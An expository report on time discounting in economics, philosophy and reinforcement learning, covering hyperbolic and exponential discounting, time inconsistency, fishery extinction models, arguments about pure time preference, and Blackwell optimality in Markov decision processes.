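# Discounting, Short-Sighted Planning and Time Inconsistency: How an Agent's Present Objective Can Undercut Its Later Goals

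## How plans over time are valued: discounting and horizons

Discounting is the practice of giving an outcome less weight the later it arrives. A person who takes $100 today over $110 next year discounts. So does a government that weighs the cost of a dam against benefits spread over a century, and so does a computer program that learns by trial and error and gives near rewards more weight than distant ones. In this report, an "agent" is anything that pursues an objective over a series of steps, including people, firms and programs. An agent's plan usually brings good and bad outcomes at many dates, so comparing two plans requires some way to reduce each to a single figure. The discount weights determine how much of the future an agent will give up for the present, and whether it will still want to follow its plan once the plan is under way.

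### Rewards, policies and the discounted sum

At each step the agent acts and receives a reward, the value an outcome has at the moment it occurs, before any discounting. Economists call the same quantity instantaneous utility. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation that may arise; Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, write it as a function from the whole history so far to the next action. Since chance may play a part, a policy yields an expected reward for each future step. The agent weights these expected rewards by their delay and adds them up:

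V = D(0)·r₀ + D(1)·r₁ + D(2)·r₂ + …

Here r₂, for example, is the expected reward two steps from now, and the discount function D(t) is the weight the agent gives now to a reward that arrives t steps from now. By convention, D(0) = 1. Only relative weights matter, because doubling every D(t) doubles the value of every policy without changing their ranking. Economists call this scheme discounted utility.

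Suppose the owner of an ageing orchard can sell the trees for timber now, for a reward of 10, or keep them and pick fruit worth 3 in each of the next five years, after which the trees die and are worth nothing. Without discounting, the fruit is worth 15, so keeping the trees is better. If each year of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, the fruit is worth 3 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590), or about 11.1, and keeping the trees is still better. If each year of delay halves it, the fruit is worth about 2.9, and selling the timber is better.

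The formula makes substantive assumptions about preferences. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that adding up rewards step by step makes a smooth life and a turbulent one equally good if their discounted totals are equal. It also implies that eating Italian food last night has no effect on whether one would prefer Italian or Thai tonight. Using a single D(t) for everything makes the agent as impatient about bananas as about holidays. Most theoretical work accepts these simplifications to isolate the effect of delay.

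### The standard discount functions

Exponential discounting, which computer scientists call geometric discounting, gives a reward t steps away the weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. Economists more often quote the discount rate ρ, where γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a rate of 5 per cent a year corresponds to an annual discount factor of about 0.952.

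Hyperbolic discounting uses weights such as 1/(1 + κt), which fall steeply at first and then more slowly. With κ = 1, the first step of delay reduces the value by half, the second by a third of what remains, and the eleventh by only a twelfth. The psychologists Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur proposed this form in the 1980s, and it fits many experimental choices better than exponential weights do. In a 1981 study by the economist Richard Thaler, the median respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years instead of $15 immediately. Frederick and colleagues convert these answers into annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. When they leave out studies with horizons of a year or less, however, the estimated rates no longer fall with delay, so the steep part of the curve may lie wholly within the first year.

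Hyperbolic weights are awkward to calculate with, so economists often replace them with the quasi-hyperbolic or β-δ form, which gives the present a weight of 1 and every later step t a weight of βδ^t, with β below 1 expressing present bias. Because β only separates the present from later steps, the agent discounts exponentially between any two later dates, by a factor of δ per step. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took this form from a 1968 model by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak of how much one generation cares about the next, and applied it to a single person's saving.

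Two cruder schemes ignore all rewards after a cutoff instead of discounting them gradually. A moving window counts rewards in full for H steps, starting with the current one, and shifts forward as time passes. Game-playing programs that search a set number of moves ahead work this way. A fixed end date counts every reward in full up to one calendar date.

The table gives the weights at five delays, with Laibson's sample values for the quasi-hyperbolic row.

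| Discount function | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.349 | 0.005 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.904 | 0.605 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0.020 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.594 | 0.588 | 0.543 | 0.363 |
| Moving window, H = 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
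| Fixed end date, 20 steps left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same end date, 5 steps left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hyperbolic weights start far below the exponential ones for γ = 0.9 and end above them, at 0.020 compared with 0.005. The hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite, so an endless stream of equal rewards has no finite value. Lattimore and Hutter avoid this by raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1, which keeps much the same shape.

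Only the fixed end date needs two rows. The other functions have time invariance, meaning their weights depend on distance from the present rather than on the calendar date, so one row applies both today and a year from now. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, illustrated the difference with the pleasure of drinking champagne on 26 September. One person may give that pleasure more weight as the day approaches, while another may value it because the day is a birthday, which is as strong a reason in January as in August.

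### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

A discount factor γ of 0.99 leads to very different plans from one of 0.9. The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It is the number of undiscounted steps that would carry the same total weight, which is 10 when γ is 0.9, 20 when it is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. In a financial example from *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026), a constant expected daily loss, discounted forever at 0.99, adds up to the same amount as 100 trading days of that loss without discounting.

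With a discount factor γ of 0.9, 35 per cent of the total weight still lies beyond the first ten steps, because the share beyond the first H steps is γ^H. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the horizon more strictly, as the first H at which no more than a small share η of the weight remains. For η = 1 per cent, this gives 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99, more than four times the rule of thumb.

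The amount of time a horizon covers also depends on how long each step lasts. A discount factor of 0.9 per day discounts the future much more steeply than 0.9 per year. Engineers can therefore choose a time span first and calculate the factor from it. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (2026) does this by setting γ = 1 − Δt/T, where T is the physical time span the controller should take into account and Δt is the length of one step. In one of its set-ups, a span of 100 time units and a step of 10 give a factor of 0.9.

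Computer scientists have another reason to keep γ below 1, unrelated to impatience. If no reward exceeds 1, a task that never ends has a value of at most 1/(1 − γ). Without discounting, the rewards from two policies may both add up to infinity, so the agent can't use the totals to choose between them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes a computational advantage. Standard algorithms estimate the value of a situation as the next reward plus γ times the estimate for the situation that follows. Each pass over all the situations multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge.

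Lattimore and Hutter mention a more philosophical reading of discounting, in which an agent faces a constant chance 1 − γ of dying at each step and cares about nothing after its death. Such an agent weights the future exactly as an exponential discounter does, and its effective horizon is its life expectancy.

### Wanting money sooner and wanting well-being sooner

An agent that discounts only because it may die would give next year's pleasure full weight if it were sure of being alive to enjoy it, so it is not fundamentally impatient. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, lists this kind of uncertainty among three ordinary reasons to prefer $100 now to $100 in a year. Another is that $100 invested now can earn interest. The third is that people who expect to be richer next year expect an extra $100 to mean less to them then.

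Pure time preference is caring less about well-being simply because it comes later. Ahmed's test offers someone a choice between an early good and a late one that is certain to be just as valuable when it comes. Anyone who still prefers the early good has a pure time preference, which none of the ordinary reasons for discounting can justify. Well-being does not earn interest, an extra unit of it is by definition worth as much as the one before, and the test removes uncertainty.

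The economist W. S. Jevons had drawn much of this distinction by 1871. As Callender (2021) recounts in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Jevons multiplied three quantities for each date: the value of an extra unit of the good at that date, the probability of getting it, and a fraction for its remoteness in time. Jevons thought a being of perfect good sense would set that fraction to one.

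Experiments rarely separate these quantities this clearly. Thaler's respondents answered questions about dollars, so their discount rates may combine impatience with doubts about whether the money would arrive and expectations about their own finances. A rate of 345 per cent a year is therefore weak evidence that anyone cares that little about their well-being a month ahead.

### From Ramsey to Strotz

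In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed no pure time preference, meaning that the nation does not discount later enjoyments, because he considered such discounting "ethically indefensible" and thought it came merely from a weak imagination. This assumption can lead to very high saving. In his illustrative figures, a family with an income of £500 a year ought to save about £300 of it.

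Later in the same paper, Ramsey did work out the case of a constant discount rate for utility, which he distinguished from the rate for money, which must match the interest rate at which one can borrow or lend. At a utility discount rate of about three-quarters of 1 per cent a year, an enjoyment counts for twice as much as the same enjoyment a century later. He held that the rate must be constant if successive generations are to share one system of preferences. If people in 1928 discounted the first fifty years more steeply than the rest, they would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 using the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would use the higher one.

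Paul Samuelson gave exponential discounting its standard formulation in a five-page article in 1937. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that his main aim was to measure utility on a scale on which the size of differences is meaningful, and that he used choices over time as the experiment. Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity" and called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a sum of discounted utilities. He also disavowed any link between utility in his sense and welfare. Economists nevertheless adopted the formula almost at once, both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute its success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest, rather than to evidence that it was true.

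Samuelson noticed that his planner would make the same decisions if it restarted the discounting at every later date. He also described "a sort of perspective phenomenon" in which people's view of the future keeps the same shape relative to where they stand as they move through time, while the weight they give to any particular year changes. Tyson (2007) quotes this passage in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*.

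Robert Strotz imagined a person who chooses the consumption plan that looks best today and is free to reconsider it later. He asked whether the person will "abide by it or disobey it" if their wants and means turn out just as they foresaw. He concluded that the person will generally disobey the plan. The exception is when the discount rate is constant, which he called the harmony case.

The orchard owner can lose the fruit through steep discounting or present bias, but of the two, only present bias makes the owner abandon an earlier plan. An owner who discounts by half for each year of delay sells the trees for 10 and forgoes fruit worth 15. This owner would have made the same choice a year earlier, because the extra year halves the value of both the timber and the fruit. A year beforehand, an owner with the quasi-hyperbolic weights from the table values the timber at 5.9 and the fruit at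 8.6, and so plans to keep the trees. When the day comes, this owner values the timber at 10 and the fruit at 8.7, and sells.

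## Steady impatience: ruining the future without changing one's mind

The steeply discounting orchard owner sells the trees as planned, and then has neither trees nor fruit. Economists have studied this kind of loss most closely in fisheries, because a fish stock, like an orchard, yields a harvest every year if its owner leaves enough of it alone. In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973), the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a rational owner may, in special circumstances, do best by fishing the stock to extinction.

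Clark's finding that a single owner with no rivals may still destroy the stock contradicted a common view of overfishing. Where anyone may fish, the stock shrinks because each boat takes what another would otherwise take, so economists expected a single owner to look after it. A 1962 study of Pacific halibut by James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner had even concluded that such an owner would never push the stock below the level that gives the largest lasting catch, however high the discount rate. According to Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, Clark's finding caused something of a sensation, though many economists treated it as a theoretical curiosity.

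### A fishery without costs

Suppose a stock of x fish grows by r·x(1 − x/K) a year, with r = 0.10 and K = 1000. K is the number of fish the waters can support, and r is the growth rate when fish are few. A full stock of 1000 does not grow. A stock of 500 grows by 25 a year, the maximum, so the owner can take 25 fish every year forever. Catching fish costs nothing, and each fish caught brings a reward of 1.

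How many fish should the owner keep? One more fish in the water raises the yearly catch by r(1 − 2x/K), which is the return on leaving it there. The owner gains by building up the stock as long as this return exceeds the discount rate ρ. The two are equal when

x = (K/2)(1 − ρ/r).

This gives 500 fish at ρ = 0, 250 at ρ = 0.05, and none once ρ reaches 0.10. The return on leaving a fish peaks at 10 per cent a year, when the stock is almost empty, so an owner who discounts more steeply than that has no reason to leave any. This threshold is specific to this fishery, and other decision problems have their own.

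Adding up present values gives the same answer. An owner who starts with a full stock and keeps x fish takes the other 1000 − x at once, then catches the yearly growth forever. A constant yearly catch has a present value of the catch divided by ρ.

| Fish kept | Yearly catch | Value at ρ = 0.02 | Value at ρ = 0.05 | Value at ρ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 1750 | 1000 | 708 |
| 250 | 18.75 | 1688 | 1125 | 906 |
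| 100 | 9 | 1350 | 1080 | 975 |
| 0 | 0 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |

At a discount rate of 12 per cent, every fish left in the water lowers the total. At 2 per cent, keeping 500 fish is worth far more than taking everything, and keeping 400 is slightly better still, with a total of 1800.

As in the orchard, no one changes their mind. Ten years before fishing begins, the owner who discounts at 12 per cent a year values taking every fish at 322 and keeping 500 at 228. The owner therefore plans from the start to wipe out the stock, and does so when fishing begins. Keeping 500 fish would have produced the same total catch after twenty years, and 3000 fish instead of 1000 after a century.

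Whether this ruins the owner depends on what the owner does with the catch. Clark's owner is a firm, which discounts money at the rate it could earn elsewhere. If it sells all 1000 fish for 1 each and invests the proceeds at 12 per cent, it receives 120 a year. If it sells only 500, it receives 85 a year, 60 in interest and 25 from fishing the rest. By selling them all, the firm exchanges a poor asset for a better one, and the loss falls on the species and on anyone who cared about it. An islander who eats the fish, and can neither store nor sell them, gets no such compensation. Leaving aside any doubt about the future, the islander's discount rate of 12 per cent can only be a pure time preference, and there are no fish left to eat in later years.

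### Harvest costs, prices and the value of a living stock

Real fish become harder to find as they become scarcer, which protects them. Suppose each fish sells for 1 and costs 100/x to catch, which is 0.10 when the stock is full and 1 when only 100 fish remain. With these costs, fishing the stock below 100 is unprofitable at any discount rate, because the next fish would sell at a loss. At 12 per cent the best lasting stock is about 221 fish instead of none. At that point, leaving a fish in the water adds to growth, which is worth about 5.6 per cent a year, and makes the other fish cheaper to catch, which is worth about 6.4 per cent.

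Munro and Sumaila report a stricter condition for extinction from Clark's own work. The owner must be able to catch even the last fish at a profit, and the discount rate must exceed 2r, which would be 20 per cent here. In the costless fishery, any discount rate above r is enough.

The protection is weak for small fish that gather in dense schools, since boats can find them about as easily when few are left. Researchers disagree about how common such cases are. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn, 1982) argued that an earlier model's case for extinction depended on special assumptions about harvest technology, and that under more realistic ones even a very slow-growing species should survive. In 2007 Grafton and colleagues claimed to have evidence that there is no threat of extinction in practice, even at high discount rates. Clark replied that the answer depends on how the catch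 responds to fishing effort and stock size. Extinction is never optimal if doubling both more than doubles the catch, but otherwise some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it optimal. Grafton and colleagues' own estimates for one fishery implied that doubling both exactly doubles the catch, which leaves extinction possible. This account comes from Munro and Sumaila, who present Clark's side (Munro had been his co-author since 1975), but the condition is a mathematical result.

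The example also assumes that a thousand fish at once are worth a thousand times as much as one. That is reasonable for a small seller in a large market, but not for an islander who fishes only to eat. Cropper and colleagues (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, dropped this assumption. They found that when the discount rate exceeds the growth potential of the species, extinction is optimal only if the stock starts small, and a large enough stock may survive.

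Rising prices, like harvest costs, raise the discount rate above which the owner would fish the stock to extinction. If the price of fish rises by 3 per cent a year, a fish left in the water gains that much in value on top of its growth, so the threshold in the costless fishery moves from 10 to 13 per cent. At a discount rate of 12 per cent, the owner would then keep 50 fish. An expected fall in prices lowers the threshold.

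A government that manages the fishery for the public makes the same calculation, but Munro and Sumaila give two reasons to expect it to leave more fish in the water. It probably discounts less steeply than a private owner, and it may count the existence of the species as a benefit in itself. That existence benefit can halt depletion even where fishing costs do not depend on the stock. It changes the rewards without changing the discount rate, so a very impatient agent may still preserve something it values having now.

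### Regret without reversal

Twenty years after eating the whole stock, the islander is hungry and wishes the fish were still there. The earlier and later selves conflict, but this does not violate time consistency, which concerns only the options that remain open. Caplin and Leahy's *The Social Discount Rate* (2004) bases an argument about public policy on such conflicts.

The conflict depends on how much the past counts. Suppose the islander discounts past meals at the same 12 per cent as future ones, so that the present always matters most. In year twenty, the original feast of 1000 fish counts for only 104. Under the plan that keeps 500 fish, the smaller feast, the catches since and the catches still to come would together count for 469. At the start, the islander preferred the larger feast. The ranking would stay the same at every date only if the islander valued past meals more the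 longer ago they were, which few people do. A fish eaten twenty years ago would have to count for nearly ten times as much as one eaten today.

Caliendo and Findley (2016), in *Dynamic Consistency and Regret*, calculated how large the disagreement might be for retirement saving. Their saver starts work at 25, retires at 65 and dies at 80, all of which is known in advance. Income after retirement is 40 per cent of what it was before, savings earn 1 per cent a year, and the saver discounts the future at 2 per cent a year. At every age the saver would still choose the rest of the original plan. At 65, however, the saver wishes to have saved about three times as much if they discount the past and the future equally, and about twice as much if they don't discount the past at all. These figures come from a model, so they show how much regret steady discounting can produce, not how much retired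 people feel.

Callender describes a steep exponential discounter who spends a fortune in one wild weekend and wakes on Monday to unpaid bills. Callender counts the regret that follows as a kind of preference reversal. Some economists answer that such regret has no bearing on choice, since nobody can act on the past.

Steady impatience can still matter to someone who chooses on another's behalf. Governments often discount public investments at the market interest rate, on the grounds that this respects how citizens trade the present against the future. Caplin and Leahy reply that the practice "rests on faith, not on logic". If a citizen at each age counts as a separate self with its own view of the whole life, the citizen's actual choices follow the wishes of the youngest self, which is the most impatient. Later selves would have wanted more saving. Caplin and Leahy conclude that, under reasonable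 assumptions, policy makers should be more patient than the people they serve. When Caliendo and Findley give every age an equal say and discount past and future alike, the saver reaches retirement with about twice the savings under the best plan.

Hindsight is also biased. A 65-year-old who gives no weight to the past would want the 25-year-old to have lived on very little, and the 25-year-old could fairly object. Regret shows that the two selves disagree, but not which of them is mistaken. Giving every age equal weight is also a moral assumption.

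### Is steady impatience irrational?

The older economists were sure that steep discounting was a fault. Alfred Marshall's example of recklessness was a person who spends money on a drinking bout instead of a new coat, and Arthur Pigou blamed such discounting on a "faulty telescopic faculty". Irving Fisher largely agreed, but conceded that poverty makes present needs so pressing that impatience becomes partly rational.

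Callender recounts that economists gave up this kind of criticism once they began to take preferences as given. On this view, they fault only inconsistent sets of preferences, never a preference on its own. A high discount rate is, in Callender's words, "your business", but economists do criticise a plan that its own maker will later abandon. Callender finds this an odd place to draw the line, and remarks that the exponential discounter's only sure virtue, "if it is one", is keeping to plans, which may serve gluttony or greed or lead to "sure ruin". A hyperbolic discounter can be more patient than an exponential one at every delay, because how steeply an agent discounts is separate from the shape of its discount curve.

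Defenders of the opposing view, temporal neutrality, hold that the timing of a good or bad event within a life makes no difference in itself to how much it should count. Henry Sidgwick thought that our feelings next year should matter to us as much as our feelings in the next minute, if we could be equally sure of them. John Rawls, in a passage quoted in *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, denied that the "mere difference of location in time" is a rational ground for caring more or less. Neutrality therefore rules out every pure time preference, including a mild and constant one.

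Neutrality within a life still allows discounting for reasons other than the date. For instance, a yearly chance of about 11 per cent of losing the stock to a storm would justify a 12 per cent discount rate, and the islander would be sensible to eat everything at once. Derek Parfit thought that people may also care less about a distant self to whom they have only weak psychological ties. Neutrality within a life doesn't protect the fish for anyone else, either. A neutral islander with forty years to live and no heirs would keep 500 fish, take 25 a year, and eat the 500 at the end.

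Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, sets out the usual argument that it is irrational to care about timing as such. A rational agent's preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences, meaning those that give no reason to prefer one thing to another, and the timing of an experience is such a difference. Podgorski applies the argument to someone who would rather have a painful operation on a Tuesday than the same operation with anaesthetic on a Monday, and thinks it plausibly extends to other preferences about time, which would include a preference for the near future.

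Nobody calls people irrational for preferring chocolate ice cream to vanilla, even though they seem to have no reason for it. Podgorski answers this objection by arguing that they do have a reason, because they enjoy the taste of chocolate more. Someone with a pure time preference has no such reason, since the later pleasure will be just as great when it comes.

Only the first step is seriously disputed. David Hume held that reason does not judge basic preferences, and that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater". On this view, the islander makes no mistake as long as they picture the hungry years accurately. A Humean can still criticize a choice that rests on a false belief. If Pigou was right about the faulty telescope, much ordinary impatience is open to this criticism, because it is a misjudgement of how the future will feel rather than a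 pure time preference.

Philosophers distinguish structural requirements of rationality, which concern whether attitudes fit together, from substantive ones, which concern whether there are good reasons for them. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples breaks a structural requirement. Meghan Sullivan, who defends temporal neutrality, regards the ban on arbitrary preferences as a basic matter of consistency. Podgorski disagrees, and seems to be right, because a preference held for no reason need not conflict with any other. The islander's preferences at 12 per cent fit together at every date when there is still something to decide, so the case against them has to be substantive. Anyone who thinks rationality is only a matter of coherence will reject that case.

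Callender also doubts that arbitrary preferences are always irrational. Someone who can see the same opera this month or next, with everything else equal, may go this month simply because it is sooner. This seems harmless, because they lose nothing by choosing the earlier date. But the islander who discounts at 12 per cent makes a large sacrifice to have fish sooner, giving up a catch of 25 fish every year for 500 more at the start.

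## How the discount factor decides what an agent will plan for

In the costless fishery, owners leave some fish in the water only if they discount at less than 10 per cent a year. A choice between a small early reward and a larger later one has a similar threshold. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 after 50 steps. The later reward is worth 10γ⁵⁰ now, so the agent waits only if γ exceeds (1/10)^(1/50), or about 0.955.

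At that discount factor the effective horizon is only about 22 steps, yet any higher value would make the agent wait 50 steps for the reward of 10. Rewards beyond the effective horizon can therefore still change the agent's choice if they are large enough. But the reward needed to offset a delay grows exponentially with the delay. If the 10 arrives after 500 steps instead of 50, the threshold rises to about 0.995, and bringing it back down to 0.955 would take a reward of 10 billion.

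### More patience can change a choice twice

Raising γ does not always move an agent from the short-term option to the long-term one. It does in the fishery, where a more patient owner always keeps at least as many fish. But an agent might instead face a choice between a split payment of 1 now and 2.8 two steps from now, and a single payment of 3.5 one step from now. The split payment is worth 1 + 2.8γ² and the single payment is worth 3.5γ.

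| γ | Split payment (1, 0, 2.8) | Single payment (0, 3.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 2.01 | 2.10 |
| 0.9 | 3.27 | 3.15 |
| 1 | 3.80 | 3.50 |

The split payment is better when γ is below about 0.44 or above about 0.81. A very impatient agent chooses it for the immediate 1, and a very patient agent chooses it for the larger total. Between those values, the agent is patient enough to wait one step for 3.5 but discounts the later 2.8 too heavily to prefer the split payment.

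Subtracting the single payment from the split payment at each step gives 1, −3.5 and 2.8, which changes sign twice. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive values of γ at which two options tie can't exceed the number of sign changes in their difference. Comparing a small early reward with a large late one gives one sign change, and hence one threshold. A mine that costs money to open, earns money for decades and then costs money to clean up gives two sign changes when compared with doing nothing. Opening it may be worthwhile at moderate discount rates but not at very high or very low ones.

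### Blackwell's theorem

In 1962 the mathematician David Blackwell proved that such reversals stop as γ approaches 1 in any finite Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the agent moves between states by choosing actions, and the rewards and the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action. The process is finite if it has finitely many states and actions. Every such process has at least one policy that is optimal for all values of γ from some point up to, but not including, 1. Researchers call such a policy Blackwell-optimal.

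Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the proof. At any given γ, the agent loses nothing by considering only policies that always take the same action in the same state. A finite process has finitely many such policies, and one with ten states and three actions in each has 59,049. The value of each policy from a given starting state is the solution to a set of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either equal everywhere or equal at only finitely many values of γ. There is therefore a last value of γ at which two different ratios tie. Above it no ranking changes, so a policy that is optimal there stays optimal all the way to 1. In the example above, the last tie is at about 0.81, and taking the split payment is Blackwell-optimal.

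A perfectly patient agent can't rely on undiscounted totals, because they may all be infinite. It could compare long-run average rewards per step, but rewards in any finite stretch of time don't affect that average. An agent that throws away rewards for a million steps before settling into the best routine has the same average as one that starts the routine at once. Blackwell-optimal policies achieve the highest possible average and avoid this waste, because throwing away rewards lowers the discounted value at every γ below 1.

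### How close to 1 is close enough?

Each Blackwell-optimal policy has its own threshold, the γ from which it remains optimal. Researchers often assumed that solving a problem at any γ above this threshold would produce a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik disprove this with a choice between three actions:

- Action A brings 1 at once.
- Action B brings 6 after one step and a loss of 8 after two.
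- Action C brings about 2.67 after one step and a loss of about 1.78 after two.

Action A is best up to γ = 1/4, B is best between 1/4 and 1/2, and A is best again from 1/2 onwards. A is therefore the only Blackwell-optimal choice, with a threshold of 1/2. At exactly γ = 3/4, A and C are both worth 1, so a program that solves the problem at 3/4 may return C, even though C is worse than A at every other γ.

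To remedy this, Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. They prove that every finite process has such a factor. In this example, it is 3/4.

Few people will need the correction by accident, because between the two thresholds the wrong policy can be optimal only at isolated values of γ. Two policies that tied over a whole range would tie everywhere. But near ties are also a problem for programs that compute approximate values. At γ = 0.74, for example, the value of action C is only about 0.0002 below that of A.

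The same work also shows, more generally, that two policies can alternate as the sole optimum over any odd number of intervals of the discount factor, with the boundaries placed anywhere. A policy that is optimal at discount factors of 0.3 and 0.7 may therefore be suboptimal at 0.5 or 0.9. The construction that proves this requires later rewards to alternate between gains and losses, so long runs of reversals are probably rare in practice.

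The Blackwell discount factor can be extremely close to 1 even in small problems. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) constructs such problems, and a simple case has only 21 states. An agent can do nothing forever, or accept a reward of −1 to toss a coin. Heads lets it toss again without a further penalty, and tails sends it back to the start. After twenty heads in a row, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. An attempt succeeds about once in a million times, so it is worthwhile only if the permanent stream of rewards is worth more than about a million. That requires an effective horizon of about a million steps, or a γ above 0.999999. Requiring one more head would double the horizon needed.

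Computing a plan at such a γ can be slow, because the running time of many standard methods grows with the effective horizon. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that linear programming can still find a Blackwell-optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem's description. They use the size of the process, its rewards and its transition probabilities to derive a γ that is guaranteed to be high enough, then solve the linear program at that γ.

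An agent that will accept a slightly worse policy needs much less patience. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) cites a result for processes in which the agent can get from any state to any other within H steps on average. In these processes, a γ of at least 1 − ε/H is enough to come within ε of the best average reward. If H = 50 and ε = 0.01, a γ of 0.9998 is enough.

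### No discount factor is safe for every problem

Blackwell's theorem guarantees that each finite process has a high enough γ, but not that a single γ is high enough for all of them. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with what he calls distracting long horizon problems. An agent can stay where it is and collect a small reward at every step, or travel H steps without reward to a place where it receives a reward of 1 at every step. If the small reward is 0.1 and H is 50, the agent travels only if γ exceeds 0.955, the same threshold as in the choice between 1 now and 10 later. If H is 5000, the threshold rises to 0.9995.

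Someone who knows the distance and both rewards can calculate a safe γ. Denis proves that knowing only two of the three is not enough, because any γ will fail on some problem that fits the known facts. How much the agent loses depends heavily on which fact is missing. If the distance is unknown, the agent may settle for a tiny fraction of what it could have had. If the distance is known and a γ close to 1 still fails, the two rewards must be nearly equal, so the agent gives up little per step by staying.

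Even a γ above the threshold may not help an agent that has to learn the values from experience. Denis ran a learning algorithm on a small problem of this type, with γ less than one ten-billionth above the threshold and an error tolerance of 0.05. In all five runs, the program learned to stay with the small reward, after about 26 billion steps on average. The two policies have almost the same value just above the threshold, so a tolerance of 0.05 is too loose to separate them. When γ was raised from 0.847 to 0.85, the program found the better policy in all five runs, even with a looser tolerance of 0.1. Five runs on one problem are too few to show how often this failure happens, but the near-equality that causes it exists at every such threshold.

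Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, find a more basic obstacle to learning. Suppose one policy earns 2 per step in the long run plus an initial bonus, and another earns 2 + θ per step with no bonus. The bonus makes the first policy Blackwell-optimal if θ is zero, but the second is Blackwell-optimal if θ is even slightly positive. No finite amount of data can establish that θ is exactly zero. They construct a learner whose chance of recommending the wrong policy still shrinks towards zero, but it can stop and certify its answer at any chosen confidence level only if exactly one policy satisfies the standard optimality equations for average reward.

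The difficulty disappears for a fixed, finite set of known problems, because any discount factor above the highest of their Blackwell discount factors works for all of them. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to shorten the reasoning of language models. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, discounted for every token (a word or piece of a word) of reasoning before it. When γ is close enough to 1, the best policy is the one most likely to be right, and among equally reliable policies, the one with the shortest reasoning.

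If γ is too low, this order no longer holds. Suppose one policy finishes at the second step and is right 80 per cent of the time, while another is always right but is equally likely to finish at the third or fourth step. When γ is below about 0.86, the faster, less reliable policy has the higher value. In Ayoub and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, training with discounting produced substantially shorter answers and matched the accuracy of training without it. Their theory assumes a finite set of policies. How much answers can shorten before accuracy falls depends on the model and the problem.

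### Where Blackwell's argument breaks down

The proof requires a finite number of policies. Suppose a prize starts at zero and grows by 1 for every step the agent leaves it alone. This process has infinitely many states, one for each size of the prize, and so infinitely many policies. Collecting the prize after n steps is worth nγⁿ, which is greatest after about 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and about 100 at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the best waiting time grows without limit, so no single policy is optimal for every γ close to 1. Waiting forever is not optimal either, because the agent never collects the prize.

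A robust Markov decision process may have no Blackwell-optimal policy, even with finitely many states and actions. In such a process, the agent doesn't know the exact transition probabilities, only a set that contains them, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) gives an example with no Blackwell-optimal policy, in which the worst-case values oscillate as γ approaches 1. This can happen even when the transition probabilities for each action in each state can vary separately from the rest.

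In that separate case the failure is mild, because some fixed policy always comes as close to optimal as one likes once γ is high enough, and it also has the best worst-case average. Grand-Clément and colleagues restore full Blackwell optimality by requiring that simple enough functions describe the set of possible probabilities, which is true of virtually all sets of this kind that people use. The failure is worse when the uncertainty links different actions in the same state, because there may be no Blackwell-optimal policy, even for very simple sets, and no policy with the best average.

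*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) examines risk-sensitive agents, which consider the variability of their total reward as well as its expected amount. Discounting shrinks later gains and losses, which makes such an agent less sensitive to later risks. The best rule for acting may therefore change from one step to the next, even though the process itself stays the same. The agent now has to choose among infinitely many policies that change over time, so the argument from a last tie no longer works.

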